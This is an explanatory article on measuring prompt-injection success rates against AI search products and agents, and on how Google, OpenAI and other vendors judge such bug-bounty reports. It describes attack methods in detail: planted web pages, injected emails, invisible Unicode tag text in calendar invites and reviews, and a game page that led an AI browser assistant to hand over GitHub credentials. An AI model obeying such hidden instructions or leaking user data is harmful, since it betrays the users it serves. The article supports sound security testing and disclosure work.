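AI search products can answer the same question differently within minutes. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked questions that could be answered yes, no or mixed, then repeated them five minutes later. The verdict changed for 11% of the questions in AI Overviews, 15% in an OpenAI search model and 27% in Perplexity's Sonar. When asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, AI Overviews first correctly said no, then said yes.

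The sources cited vary even more. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) put the same questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, AI Mode and Perplexity up to ten times within 24 hours. On average, only 32% to 43% of the sources cited in either of two answers to the same question appeared in both, depending on the subject. Answers from one day to the next overlapped about as much, so most of the variation seems to come from chance rather than changes to the web or the products.

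Shopping answers are similarly unstable. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) reports that two AI Overviews for the same query shared 42% of the products they recommended between them, and two ChatGPT answers shared only 18%. A rival product can therefore disappear from an answer even when no planted page is involved. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, calls each response "one draw from a distribution".

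Models, search indexes and filters also change without notice. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* repeated its queries after about two months and found that only 18% of the links in AI Overviews overlapped, compared with 45% for ordinary search results. If an attack works in July and fails in September, a single attempt on each date can't show whether the vendor fixed it.

This is also why Google's reviewers can struggle to tell a mistaken report from an effect that appears once in a hundred tries. The company said in 2024 that the same input may produce different responses even with the same model and settings.

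### How many attempts are enough

Suppose an attack works 1% of the time. A reviewer who tries it 100 times has about a 37% chance of never seeing it work (0.99^100). To have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, the reviewer needs 299 tries. Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the programme's first year, so trying each one 299 times would have taken almost 42,000 attempts. Testers can save reviewers much of this work by stating how many attempts they made and how many succeeded.

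Even an honest count leaves some uncertainty about the true rate. Statisticians express this with a confidence interval, a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson interval is a common choice for success rates and works well with small samples. If an attack succeeds in a share *s* of *n* attempts, the 95% Wilson interval contains every true rate *p* for which

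(*s* − *p*)² ≤ 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*.

If an attack works in 7 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 40% to 89%. OpenAI requires some attacks to be reproducible at least 50% of the time, and this result doesn't show that the attack meets that threshold. If it works in 35 of 50 attempts, the observed rate is still 70%, but the interval narrows to about 56% to 81%, which is entirely above the threshold.

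If a tester tries an attack 50 times after a fix and it never works, its true success rate could still be about 6%, because an attack with that rate would fail 50 times in a row about 5% of the time.

Comparing two versions of an attack takes more attempts than measuring one. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested planted instructions on a small agent built on GPT-4o-mini, with 20 trials for each version. Instructions that claimed authority or urgency worked 12 times, and plainly worded ones worked 5 times. This gap of 35 percentage points narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. A tester who compares hidden instructions with hidden reviews in 20 attempts each could easily get a similarly inconclusive result.

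Testers should also choose the number of attempts in advance and report all of them. Someone who stops at the first success, or discards failures as glitches, will overstate the rate.

### Splitting the rate into stages

A planted page does harm only if the product retrieves it, the model follows its instructions, and the result hurts someone. Suppose the product retrieves the page in 20% of attempts, the model follows the instructions in 60% of those cases, and half of those cases lead to harm. The attack then works 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5). A test in which the page is given directly to the model skips retrieval, so it would produce a figure of 30%. That figure is correct for pages that have already been retrieved, but the 6% figure estimates how often the attack works when someone just asks the product a question.

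Laboratory tests usually measure something closer to the second figure. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) points out that most evaluations assume the malicious text has already reached the model. But in its tests on 11 document collections, natural queries never retrieved ordinary planted text.

Live tests can include retrieval. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one page on each of 56 subjects about which the web had little reliable information. They then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, and recorded whether each answer cited the page, used its content without a link, listed the link without using the content, or did none of these. The page appeared in some form in 31% of cases, and in 42.3% when its website had medium or high visibility to search engines. Only 26.8% of the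 cited or used content came with a warning. Counting only content that appeared without a warning as a success lowers the overall rate to about 22%. The questions included the attacker's terms, so these rates apply only to people who already use those terms.

Counting how many trials reach each stage can also change the explanation for a result. In Rashidi's experiment, the attack succeeded in 60% of trials when the instructions were in the result of the agent's first step, and in 20% when they were in the result of its second. The lower rate may not mean that the agent was more resistant, because it finished before reaching the instructions in 13 of the 20 second-step trials. When it did reach them, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 first-step trials and 4 of 7 second-step trials. These numbers are too small to show any difference in resistance.

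The largest public set of stage-by-stage counts comes from an email assistant, not a search product. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, ran a public competition in which teams wrote emails meant to make a simulated assistant send a message without permission. The first phase produced these results:

| Stage | Emails remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| A team submitted the email | 371,000 | |
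| The assistant retrieved it | 362,000 | 98% |
| The defences did not detect it | 180,000 | 50% |
| The assistant used its email tool | 7,200 | 4% |
| The message had the right address | 6,100 | 85% |
| It also had the right content | 3,000 | 49% |

Fewer than 1% of the emails passed every stage. Retrieval was unusually easy because the assistant always received the attacker's email in two of the four levels.

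The same data show that multiplying separately measured rates can be misleading. The assistant used the tool for 19% of the emails that the defences detected, but for only 4% of those they missed. Emails that were better at commanding the assistant were apparently also easier to detect. Across both groups, the assistant used the tool for about 11%. Multiplying that rate by the 50% of emails that went undetected suggests that nearly 6% of retrieved emails would pass both stages, but only 2% did. Testers should therefore measure each stage among the attempts that passed the one before it.

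Some attacks fail before retrieval because the product doesn't search the web. In their repeated tests, Schulte and colleagues found that only 42% of ChatGPT's responses cited a source, which they attribute to its tendency not to search when asked for definitions. Whether Google shows an AI answer is more predictable. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared repeats of the same query on different days and found that the presence or absence of an AI Overview matched in about 96% of cases.

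Testers have to decide what counts as harm. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 attack runs on one AI agent, graded in two ways. The two gradings gave similar rates for complete successes (5.6% and 5.3%), but the rates were 7.6% and 12.6% when partial successes were included. Writing down the definition of success before starting prevents testers from choosing the more impressive figure afterwards.

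### Why repeated attempts may not be independent

The calculations above assume that one attempt doesn't affect the next. Asking ten questions in one conversation breaks this assumption, because the model's input for each new question includes its earlier answers. If the first answer praises the planted kettle, the second may do so even if the product doesn't retrieve the page again. Starting a new conversation helps, but the account's saved memories may still affect the answer.

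Repeated attempts may not be independent even when they come from separate accounts. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, found that services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one account's question with a copy of a page fetched for another. Answers could reflect the old version of a page for 30 minutes to a day or more after it changed. Fifty quick attempts may therefore all depend on one visit to the page. A comparison test done soon after the tester removes the page may still use the saved copy, and a page that once failed to load may stay out of answers after the tester repairs it.

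Chen and colleagues could tell when a service had reused a stored page because they put unguessable codes in their pages and checked the server's log. If an answer contained a code that hadn't appeared in earlier answers, and the log showed no new visit, the service had used a stored copy. Counting visits alone would have misled them, since xAI's service typically sent six requests for a single question.

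When attempts are correlated, a result looks more certain than it is. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on AI coding agents, notes that correlated attempts weaken the usual interpretation of a Wilson interval. In an extreme case, a tester makes ten attempts in each of five sessions, and all the attempts in a session always turn out the same way. The tester then has only five independent results. If all five are failures, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 45%, whereas fifty independent failures would put the upper limit at about 6%.

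You also can't learn much about other questions by repeating one. In the study by Schulte and colleagues, repeated answers shared over 80% of their sources or brands for some questions and less than 20% for others. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that the sources behind AI Overviews and Gemini's answers were less consistent than ordinary Google results across devices, locations and tiny edits, such as changing "what is" to "what's". It is better to spread 50 attempts over several questions, days and accounts, and to report the result for each question as well as the total.

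### What to record

A screenshot leaves out most of what another person needs to repeat the test. For every attempt, including the failures, testers should record:

- the time and time zone, and when they published, changed or removed any planted page
- the account, including whether they were logged in, its subscription, and its history and saved memories
- the country or region, language and type of device
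- the model label that the product displayed, and whether they used the consumer product or the developer interface (API)
- the full transcript, with the exact question, every source listed and any warning
- the results of control runs with no planted page or a harmless version of it
- the last stage the attack reached, with the server log as evidence where possible

For search, it matters a great deal whether an attack is tested on the consumer product or through the API. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put the same 401 questions to ChatGPT's website and to the matching model through OpenAI's API, three times each with search on. Only 4% of the web addresses cited appeared in both the website's and the API's answers. An attack that works through the API may therefore depend on pages that ChatGPT's users would not receive. They used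 the website without logging in and collected all the answers within a week, which limited the effects of personalisation and product changes.

If testers leave out details, the vendor may not be able to recover them from its own records. In 2024, Google was still planning to explore how to collect the data needed to reproduce such reports without harming users' privacy.

### When a low rate still matters

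The number of people an attack reaches depends on both its success rate and how many people might encounter it. Encarnación and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. If one in 10,000 of those users asked a question in a given week that a planted page could affect, that would be 90,000 people. An attack that works 6% of the time would reach 5,400 of them, and one that works 1% of the time would reach 900.

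Planted pages work best on obscure subjects, which few people ask about. If only 100 people a week ask about a little-known brand of kettle, an attack that works 1% of the time affects about one of them. Multiplying the success rate for an invented subject by a product's total number of users would greatly exaggerate the danger. The rate for a popular question is more useful, but it is harder to measure safely because real users might see the planted page.

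Attackers can also improve a low success rate with practice. In the competition run by Abdelnabi and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the emails succeeded, but many teams eventually did. At the level where the attack had to steal a figure from another email and the assistant was GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that faced a text filter succeeded at least once, compared with about 17% of those that faced all the defences together. Across all levels, successful teams made an average of 89 failed submissions before they beat the text filter, and 506 before they beat a language model that checked for attacks. Those failures lowered the success rate per email but had little consequence for the teams.

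Someone attacking an AI search product can practise in the same way, using their own account as the victim, and then publish only the version that works best. A better measure for this kind of attacker is how often a determined team succeeds within a fixed number of attempts. *Cortex* therefore counts a whole series of adaptive attempts as one trial.

How much a low success rate matters also depends on the harm. A page that gets its kettle recommended in 70% of answers may cost each buyer a few pounds. An attack that steals a private conversation about an illness in 1% of attempts is harder for a reviewer to reproduce, but could do far more damage to each person it affects.

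## How vendors separate a vulnerability from an accepted risk

A tester may consider an attack that steals private conversations serious even if it succeeds only 1% of the time, but the vendor decides whether to treat the weakness as a vulnerability. Its staff check the report against the programme's rules and judge whether the product should change. They class the weakness as a vulnerability if they agree that it is a security or abuse flaw they should fix. If they knowingly leave it in place because the harm seems small, the behaviour is intended or a fix would be impractical, it is an accepted risk.

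### Four outcomes of a report

When a reported problem is real, the vendor decides separately whether to change the product and whether to pay the person who reported it. At Google, product teams make the changes and a reward panel sets the payments. Testers who treat these as one decision can easily misread the vendor's reply.

The best result for a tester is that the vendor fixes the problem and pays, as Google did when Tenable reported the flaw in Gemini's browsing tool.

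A vendor can also fix a problem without paying the person who reported it, either because someone else reported it first or because the vendor accepts reports but never pays for them. Piao and colleagues found that about 16% of AI companies run such unpaid programmes.

Google routes reports of false answers and jailbreaks to a content team through the feedback buttons in its products. Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that these buttons also record details, such as the model version, that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour. The two executives describe the remedy as long-term safety training for the whole model, so the person who complained may never learn whether the complaint had any effect.

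Finally, the vendor may leave the product as it is. For example, GitHub excludes some AI issues from its bug bounty because it accepts "the low risk as a security/usability tradeoff" (quoted in Piao et al.).

When a vendor calls a finding "out of scope", it means only that the tester won't get a reward. The vendor may still fix the problem, pass it to a content team or do nothing, and the tester often can't tell which from the reply.

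### Five tests that most rules share

Vendors word their rules differently, but most of them ask some version of these questions:

1. Does the problem harm someone other than the tester?
2. Does it change a victim's account or expose a victim's data?
3. Can the vendor reproduce it?
4. Is it new to the vendor?
5. Can the vendor make a specific change that fixes it?

Requiring a vulnerability to have a victim excludes most jailbreaks. A user could still use a jailbroken answer to hurt others, but vendors discount this risk if the answer was easy to get anyway. In its first detailed criteria for AI bugs, Google (2023) excluded harmful answers that were already available online. OpenAI likewise excludes jailbreaks that only produce information people can easily find with a search engine.

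A changed account or a leak gives the reviewer something definite to check. Google's 2023 criteria covered attacks in which someone tampers with a model's training data to influence a victim's session, but only if the model's output then changed the victim's account or data. This requirement suits assistants that send emails or unlock doors better than it suits AI search, because a search product mostly affects its users through its answers. A false answer can lose them money or harm their health without changing their account or data.

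Reproducibility matters because a product team can do little about a problem it can't observe. Meta excludes AI issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced", according to Piao and colleagues, and OpenAI sets a required reproduction rate, as a percentage, for some attacks.

It has become harder to judge whether a report is new as testers use AI to find flaws and write reports. Google's *Expanding Transparency* states that the company receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report has tripled in length. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty programme for open-source software. Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) quotes Google as blaming automated submissions, most of them invalid. The pause doesn't affect Google's separate programme for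 AI products, but reviewers there may face similar pressure. A duplicate can still describe a serious flaw, and if several testers find the same weakness independently, criminals can probably find it too.

The requirement that a vulnerability have a specific fix is the hardest to apply to AI products. OpenAI explained in its security bounty rules that problems with a model's behaviour are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google takes a similar view of jailbreaks, but it said in 2024 that they do real harm and that it was working on better protections. Leaving jailbreaks out of a bounty therefore doesn't mean Google has accepted every risk they create.

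Piao and colleagues counted the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI issues. The most common was that the tester had shown too little impact (8 mentions). Vendors also said that the model was behaving as expected (7), that they couldn't reproduce the problem (5), that the risk was low (4) and that they couldn't patch the problem (2). Expected behaviour and low risk don't correspond neatly to any of the five tests, so a vendor may still decide that the feature is worth the risk even when a report passes all five.

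### Google's rules from 2023 to 2025

Google's 2023 criteria covered five kinds of attack, including theft of a model and extraction of its training data. Of the five, prompt attacks are the most relevant to AI search, and two kinds of prompt injection qualified. One is invisible to the victim and changes the victim's account or something the victim owns. The other affects a tool whose response "is used to make decisions that directly affect victim users".

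The second description is broad enough that it could cover a shopper's decision to buy a kettle on AI Mode's advice, since that decision directly affects the shopper. But Google may have meant only automated decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and the criteria are unclear on this point.

Google also accepted reports of an extracted system prompt if the prompt contained sensitive information. In the thread *Security bug in one of the models of gemini* on Google's developer forum, a user claimed to have obtained a system prompt "and even more". The user said the bounty programme had told them to contact the product directly, and asked how to do that when the product was Gemini. This account is unverified, but if it is accurate, the programme may have decided that the prompt wasn't sensitive.

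Google received more than 140 reports in the first year under these criteria. About one in six, or roughly 23, led a product team to make a change, which Google says is similar to the rate across its bounty programmes. Google paid more than $50,000 in total, which would average a little over $2,000 per report if only those 23 earned money.

We can't tell how many of the other reports described accepted risks. Some were probably duplicates or mistakes, and Google says many researchers were finding problems outside the programme's scope, especially jailbreaks. But the similar rate across its programmes suggests that AI reports were no less useful to Google than reports about ordinary software.

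In March 2025, AI reports fell under Google's programme for abuse. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguished a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which often comes with a useful feature. For example, if an app lets people upload their contacts to see which friends use it, a spammer could upload millions of numbers to build a list of users. The vendor can keep the feature and limit how many contacts each person may check.

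This makes the fifth test less strict, since a vendor can reduce an abuse risk without eliminating it. Google called Tenable's Gemini finding an "Abuse Risk", but the label didn't mean that Google had accepted the risk, since it paid for the finding and fixed the problem.

Google set rewards for abuse reports by combining impact with probability. Impact included privacy violations, financial loss and the number of users at risk. Probability depended on what an attacker needed beforehand, such as access to the victim's device, and on whether the victim was likely to notice. A report rated high on both could earn up to $13,337, while one rated low on both earned public credit but no money. Google warned that assessing abuse could take longer than a week because reviewers had to work out how a real attacker would behave and what existing defences would do. This may partly explain why Google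 took seven weeks to assign a severity level to Tenable's finding.

### The October 2025 programme

In October 2025, Google moved AI issues into a separate programme with one set of rules for both security and abuse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that a flaw belongs there if interaction with a language model or another generative system is integral to it. An ordinary coding error on a page that displays an AI answer would presumably belong elsewhere.

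The rules sort findings into eight categories and products into three tiers. AI features in Google Search are in the flagship tier, along with the Gemini apps and core Workspace applications such as Gmail. The standard tier includes the developer tool AI Studio and the coding agent Jules. Most of Google's other AI integrations are in the lowest tier.

Google's top base reward is $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The same attack on a standard product earns up to $15,000. Leaks of sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in flagship and standard products and up to $10,000 in the lowest tier. Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise a payment to $30,000.

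AI Overviews and AI Mode are among the products for which Google pays most, but testers may struggle to earn the top reward with them because a product that mainly reads and summarises web pages has few ways to change someone's account. Testers are more likely to find a leak, or an attack that persistently changes what the product does for another user, which Google also lists.

Press accounts disagree about whether the programme accepts prompt injection. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine report that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases where a model's behaviour departs from what its developer intended) are out of scope. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists an injected prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door as a qualifying attack. heise online's *Google* also includes injections that are invisible to the victim and change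 the victim's account, but its wording is so close to the 2023 criteria that it may describe the older rules.

These accounts are compatible if Google judges an injection by its result. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes harmful "rogue actions" by an AI system as a category the programme rewards and gives prompt injection as one possible cause. On that reading, an injection that only makes Gemini write something odd would earn nothing, while one that unlocks a door could earn the top reward.

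Google's vocabulary may have added to the confusion. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* uses "prompt injection" both for queries that an attacker types and for malicious content that an attacker shares with a victim. Typed injections usually affect only the attacker's session, so they fail the first test, as jailbreaks do. In a passage that TechRadar quotes, Google asks people to report content problems through product feedback, and it names jailbreaks and alignment issues but not prompt injection. The best reading is that Google excludes prompt injection as a finding in itself but accepts it when it leads to one of the listed harms.

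### OpenAI's safety bounty

OpenAI announced its public Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, 2026, to cover abuse and safety risks that don't meet its definition of a security vulnerability. Its safety and security teams review the reports and may move them between this programme and its security bug bounty, so a tester who picks the wrong one shouldn't have to start again.

OpenAI's rules focus on agents. OpenAI accepts a report that an attacker's text can hijack an agent only if the hijack works at least 50% of the time. It also accepts reports that an agent did something forbidden on OpenAI's own website at scale, or took another action that could plausibly cause material harm. The rules also cover leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade its account controls, such as suspensions.

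Ordinary ChatGPT search may not count as an agent. OpenAI's announcement names its browser, ChatGPT Agent and "similar agentic products". SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* describes the category more broadly, as products that act for the user or access data as the user, including "other ChatGPT tools". A search that can draw on the user's saved memories seems to fit that description, but one without access to private data may not.

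Jailbreaks and other ways of getting around OpenAI's content policy are out of scope if they don't lead to demonstrable harm. One example OpenAI gives is a jailbreak that makes the model use rude language. For flaws outside the listed categories, OpenAI may pay if the tester shows a direct path to user harm and provides "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This makes the fifth test an explicit condition and requires the tester to do some of the work of designing a fix. SecurityWeek reports that the top reward, $7,500, is for severe and consistently reproducible problems that come with clear recommendations.

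The 50% rule may be somewhat flexible. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* quotes OpenAI's programme page as accepting "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact". The tester must prove that the result wasn't a fluke. OpenAI doesn't explain how the two rules fit together, so a tester with a severe but unreliable attack can't predict whether OpenAI will accept it.

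The same essay, written in 2026, reports that the programme had rewarded only six vulnerabilities since July 2025, before the public announcement. The average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. The essay's most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but it also suggests that few people may have known about the programme or that OpenAI may have interpreted its rules narrowly. We can't determine which explanation is right from six rewards, because OpenAI hasn't published the reports it rejected or its reasons for rejecting them.

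Google plans to automatically publish reports submitted on or after December 1, 2026 that earn at least $10,000 in its main bounty programme. This should help testers see what Google values most, but they will learn little about how it separates a small vulnerability from an accepted risk.

### How other vendors draw the line

Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for common types of vulnerability in AI systems. Piao and colleagues list it among the few severity frameworks designed for AI. They found that Microsoft had changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor they studied, mostly in how it evaluates and prices reports. A severity table helps reviewers treat similar reports alike, but it doesn't make an excluded type of problem eligible for a bounty.

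Anthropic pays for jailbreaks, but only in a restricted programme that tests one of its defences. Testers must find a new technique that gets a model to answer a fixed set of harmful questions about biology. OpenAI has run a similar private programme with five questions and a reward of $25,000. These programmes address some of Google's practical objections to paying for jailbreaks. The fixed questions define success, and requiring one technique to work on all of them excludes the many small tricks that work only once. But the programmes cover a narrow danger and require testers to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement, so they are of little use to someone who finds a jailbreak in an ordinary search session.

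| Programme | What it mainly pays for | What it excludes or restricts | Highest advertised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI programme | Changes to a victim's account or data, leaks and other listed harms | Jailbreaks, false answers and other content problems | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents that cause harm or leak data | Jailbreaks, and content-policy bypasses without demonstrable harm | $7,500 |
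| Microsoft's Copilot bounty | Security flaws in Copilot | Content problems | $30,000 |
| Anthropic's jailbreak programme | New jailbreaks that work across a fixed set of dangerous questions | Open only to testers it accepts or invites | $35,000 |

xAI takes reports about Grok through HackerOne, which lets testers label a report with an AI-specific category. Piao and colleagues point out that such a label makes a problem reportable without telling the tester whether a particular vendor accepts it.

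### A survey of 264 vendors

Piao and colleagues studied 264 AI companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They searched for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no way to report a vulnerability to 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI issues in their policies. Among companies that provide models, about half mentioned AI, and only 8% had no reporting channel.

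The researchers then counted how the policies treated particular problems:

| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Flaws in authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

These counts are a better guide than the paper's percentages, which are inconsistent. Its acceptance rate for hallucinations, for example, is 17% in one passage and 14% in another. The counts are also so small that the total in scope would double if three more vendors accepted jailbreaks.

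Vendors most consistently accept a problem as a vulnerability when its name describes the harm to the victim. The same attack can be called "unauthorised access to data", which describes the harm, or "prompt injection", which describes the method. A tester whose planted page extracts a private conversation should therefore report the leak first. Calling the finding a prompt injection is accurate, but a reviewer may then compare it with harmless tricks.

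Piao and colleagues discuss two ways to interpret the rules. The first treats AI security as ordinary security, so a vendor should pay to fix a leak whether a prompt or a database command caused it. The second treats AI flaws as special because engineers may have to retrain a model instead of correcting a line of code. The researchers find it worrying that vendors release products with weaknesses they admit they can't fix directly. But the two views are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because a vendor can close the route the data took without retraining the model, as with most of the leaks Willison collected.

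The survey ends in August 2025, before Google's new programme and OpenAI's safety bounty. It also covers written policies, which don't always match what a company does. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code on a user's machine, even though its policy didn't mention AI vulnerabilities.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents. Exposure to toxic content and false or misleading information together accounted for 47% of the incidents, but only a minority of vendors accepted reports of harmful content. The database relies on news coverage and public submissions, so it probably overstates harms that are easy to see. Even so, the comparison suggests that bounty rules reflect what security teams know how to fix more than which problems are most common.

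### Five findings under Google's and OpenAI's rules

Suppose an independent tester has found five problems in an AI search product. Google and OpenAI would probably treat them as follows:

| Finding | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A planted page steers a product recommendation | Probably no reward; feedback or a spam report | Probably no reward unless an agent acts on the recommendation |
| A planted page sends the user's location to an attacker | Probably eligible as a leak of sensitive data | Eligible if it works at least half the time and the product counts as an agent; otherwise possibly a security report |
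| A user jailbreaks the product in their own session | Out of scope; product feedback | Out of scope, apart from occasional private programmes |
| The product gives a wrong medical answer | Out of scope; product feedback | Probably out of scope, with a possible exception |
| A planted page hijacks the product in 20% of attempts | Depends on the harm and on whether staff can reproduce it | Fails the 50% rule, with a possible exception for high impact |

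The leaked location fits the rules best because the leak has a victim, exposes data and has an obvious fix, which is to block the route the data took. The main uncertainty is whether a city is sensitive enough to qualify, and a home address would make a stronger report.

The steered recommendation also has an attacker and a victim, but it doesn't change an account or expose any data. If an OpenAI agent bought the kettle for the user, the planted text would have caused a harmful action and the report might qualify. If the shopper reads the recommendation and buys the kettle herself, the loss could be the same, but the finding looks like a content problem. The tester has an even weaker case if the page contains only false praise, because there is no prompt injection to report.

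Under its older abuse rules, Google accepted reports of techniques for changing a business's rating on Google Maps with large numbers of fake reviews that its systems failed to detect. It didn't accept a report about one business with suspicious ratings. By the same reasoning, a report of a general method of steering AI Mode might have qualified, and would have been stronger than a report of one rigged answer. Under the new AI programme, Google can still reward other security and abuse issues at its discretion, so a tester with a general method might reasonably submit it there as well as reporting the page as spam.

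A wrong medical answer can hurt a stranger, recur whenever someone asks the question and be new to the vendor. It fails the other two tests because it changes no account and usually has no specific fix. OpenAI's exception for direct harm might apply if the tester could identify a cause that engineers can correct, such as the product consistently reading the wrong column of a dosage table. A tester who knows only that the dose is wrong has to use the feedback button.

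The 20% hijack is difficult for a different reason. Suppose it leaks the user's conversation whenever it works. That harm clearly belongs in a bounty programme, and neither Google's 2023 criteria nor its abuse rules set a minimum success rate. A Google reviewer would need 14 independent attempts to have at least a 95% chance of seeing the attack work (1 − 0.8^14 ≈ 0.96). For an attack that works half the time, five attempts are enough. Requiring a 50% success rate would therefore save the reviewer nine attempts, which doesn't seem enough to justify refusing reports of serious leaks, although a high threshold may also discourage people from submitting flukes.

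OpenAI's rule also doesn't specify what counts as one attempt. If a user encounters the hostile page in four separate conversations, an attack that works 20% of the time has a 59% chance of working at least once (1 − 0.8^4), assuming the attempts are independent. A tester could present the four conversations as one realistic attack and claim to meet the threshold, but OpenAI might count them as four attempts with a 20% success rate. The tester should report both figures and argue for the exception based on the harm.

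## Rejected reports and the arguments over them

A tester whose attack falls short of a threshold can run it again or argue for an exception. Testers have fewer options when a vendor understands the attack and still declines to fix it. The two sides then argue over whether the vendor or its users should bear the risk. Google and the security company FireTail had this argument in 2025 over an attack that used text people can't see. In 2026, another security company, LayerX, reported that it had used a game to get six AI browsers and assistants to ignore their safeguards, and that only one vendor had fixed the problem.

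### Text that Gemini reads and people can't see

Unicode, the standard that gives every character on a computer a number, includes a block of "tag" characters that mirror ordinary letters. According to Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024), these characters are officially meant to be invisible. A language model may still receive them, so an attacker can write text for the model that the user doesn't see. Security researchers call this ASCII smuggling, after the basic character set that the tags copy.

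FireTail's Viktor Markopoulos tried it on six assistants. According to Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025), Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were susceptible, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude were not.

His main demonstration used Google Calendar. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, which he wrote as vict0ni, describes an invitation whose title appeared on the victim's screen as "Meeting". Gemini read the title to the user as "Meeting. It is optional." He could also replace the meeting's description, its link and the organiser's details. Gemini processed the hidden text even if the victim hadn't accepted the invitation.

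FireTail reported an ASCII smuggling attack on Gemini to Google on September 18, 2025, and published its findings after receiving a "no action" response, according to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google as saying that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (tricking a person rather than breaking into a system) and that taking action "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". These quotations come from FireTail, so outsiders can't see what else Google wrote. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* also says that Google holds the user responsible, but that seems to be the reporter's interpretation.

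Google had accepted an earlier report as a valid bug. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* says that the blog's author first reported the root cause of the Jules vulnerability, that Gemini models obey invisible text, in February 2024, and that Google passed the report to the product team. The models were less capable then, but after the release of Gemini 2.5 in 2025 they often followed such text, and Google's coding agent Jules still did so in August 2025.

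The two decisions don't strictly contradict each other. The 2024 report was about how the model behaves, whereas the calendar attack does harm only if a person believes what Gemini tells them. But after accepting the first report, Google can hardly argue that the behaviour isn't a flaw at all.

### What carries over to web search

FireTail also described an attack closer to the travel kettle example. A customer posts a positive review of a phone, with an invisible sentence that recommends a scam shop, and an AI summary of the reviews repeats the recommendation. Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini* reports that Markopoulos got Gemini to recommend a potentially malicious site for discounted phones.

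If Gemini follows instructions in invisible text in a calendar entry, it will probably also follow them in invisible text from a web page, provided the text reaches it intact. That is harder to achieve, because an attacker can send an invitation straight to a victim, whereas a search product has to index the page, retrieve it and keep the invisible characters when it extracts the text. The calendar test didn't cover any of those steps.

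*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on other models. Graves put invisible instructions inside trivia questions and collected 8,308 answers from five OpenAI and Anthropic models. Without tools or an explanation of the encoding, the models followed the instructions at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running code, they did so between 0% and 11% of the time. The rate approached 100% for some models only when they had the tool and the system prompt also explained the encoding, and someone who hides instructions in a web page can't write the system prompt. Graves didn't test Gemini, which Embrace The Red found could interpret the invisible characters "quite reliably", so his low figures are weak evidence about Google's products.

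Website owners can already hide text in simpler ways than using invisible characters, as the *Guardian* did in its test of ChatGPT search. Invisible characters would probably help attackers most in comments and reviews, where attackers can supply words but can't control how the page displays them. Testers could check this on their own blog by posting the same harmless sentence in two comments, one with visible characters and one with invisible characters.

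### A game that rewarded wrong answers

An AI browser has a built-in assistant that can read pages, click and type for the user, often on sites where the user is logged in. LayerX built a web page with a puzzle based on the video game *BioShock*, in which the player character is brainwashed, and called its attack BioShocking. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once the assistant was following the game's rules, the game sent it to another address to copy some text. The address led to the user's work account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and the text was login credentials. The assistant copied them and handed them over to win the game.

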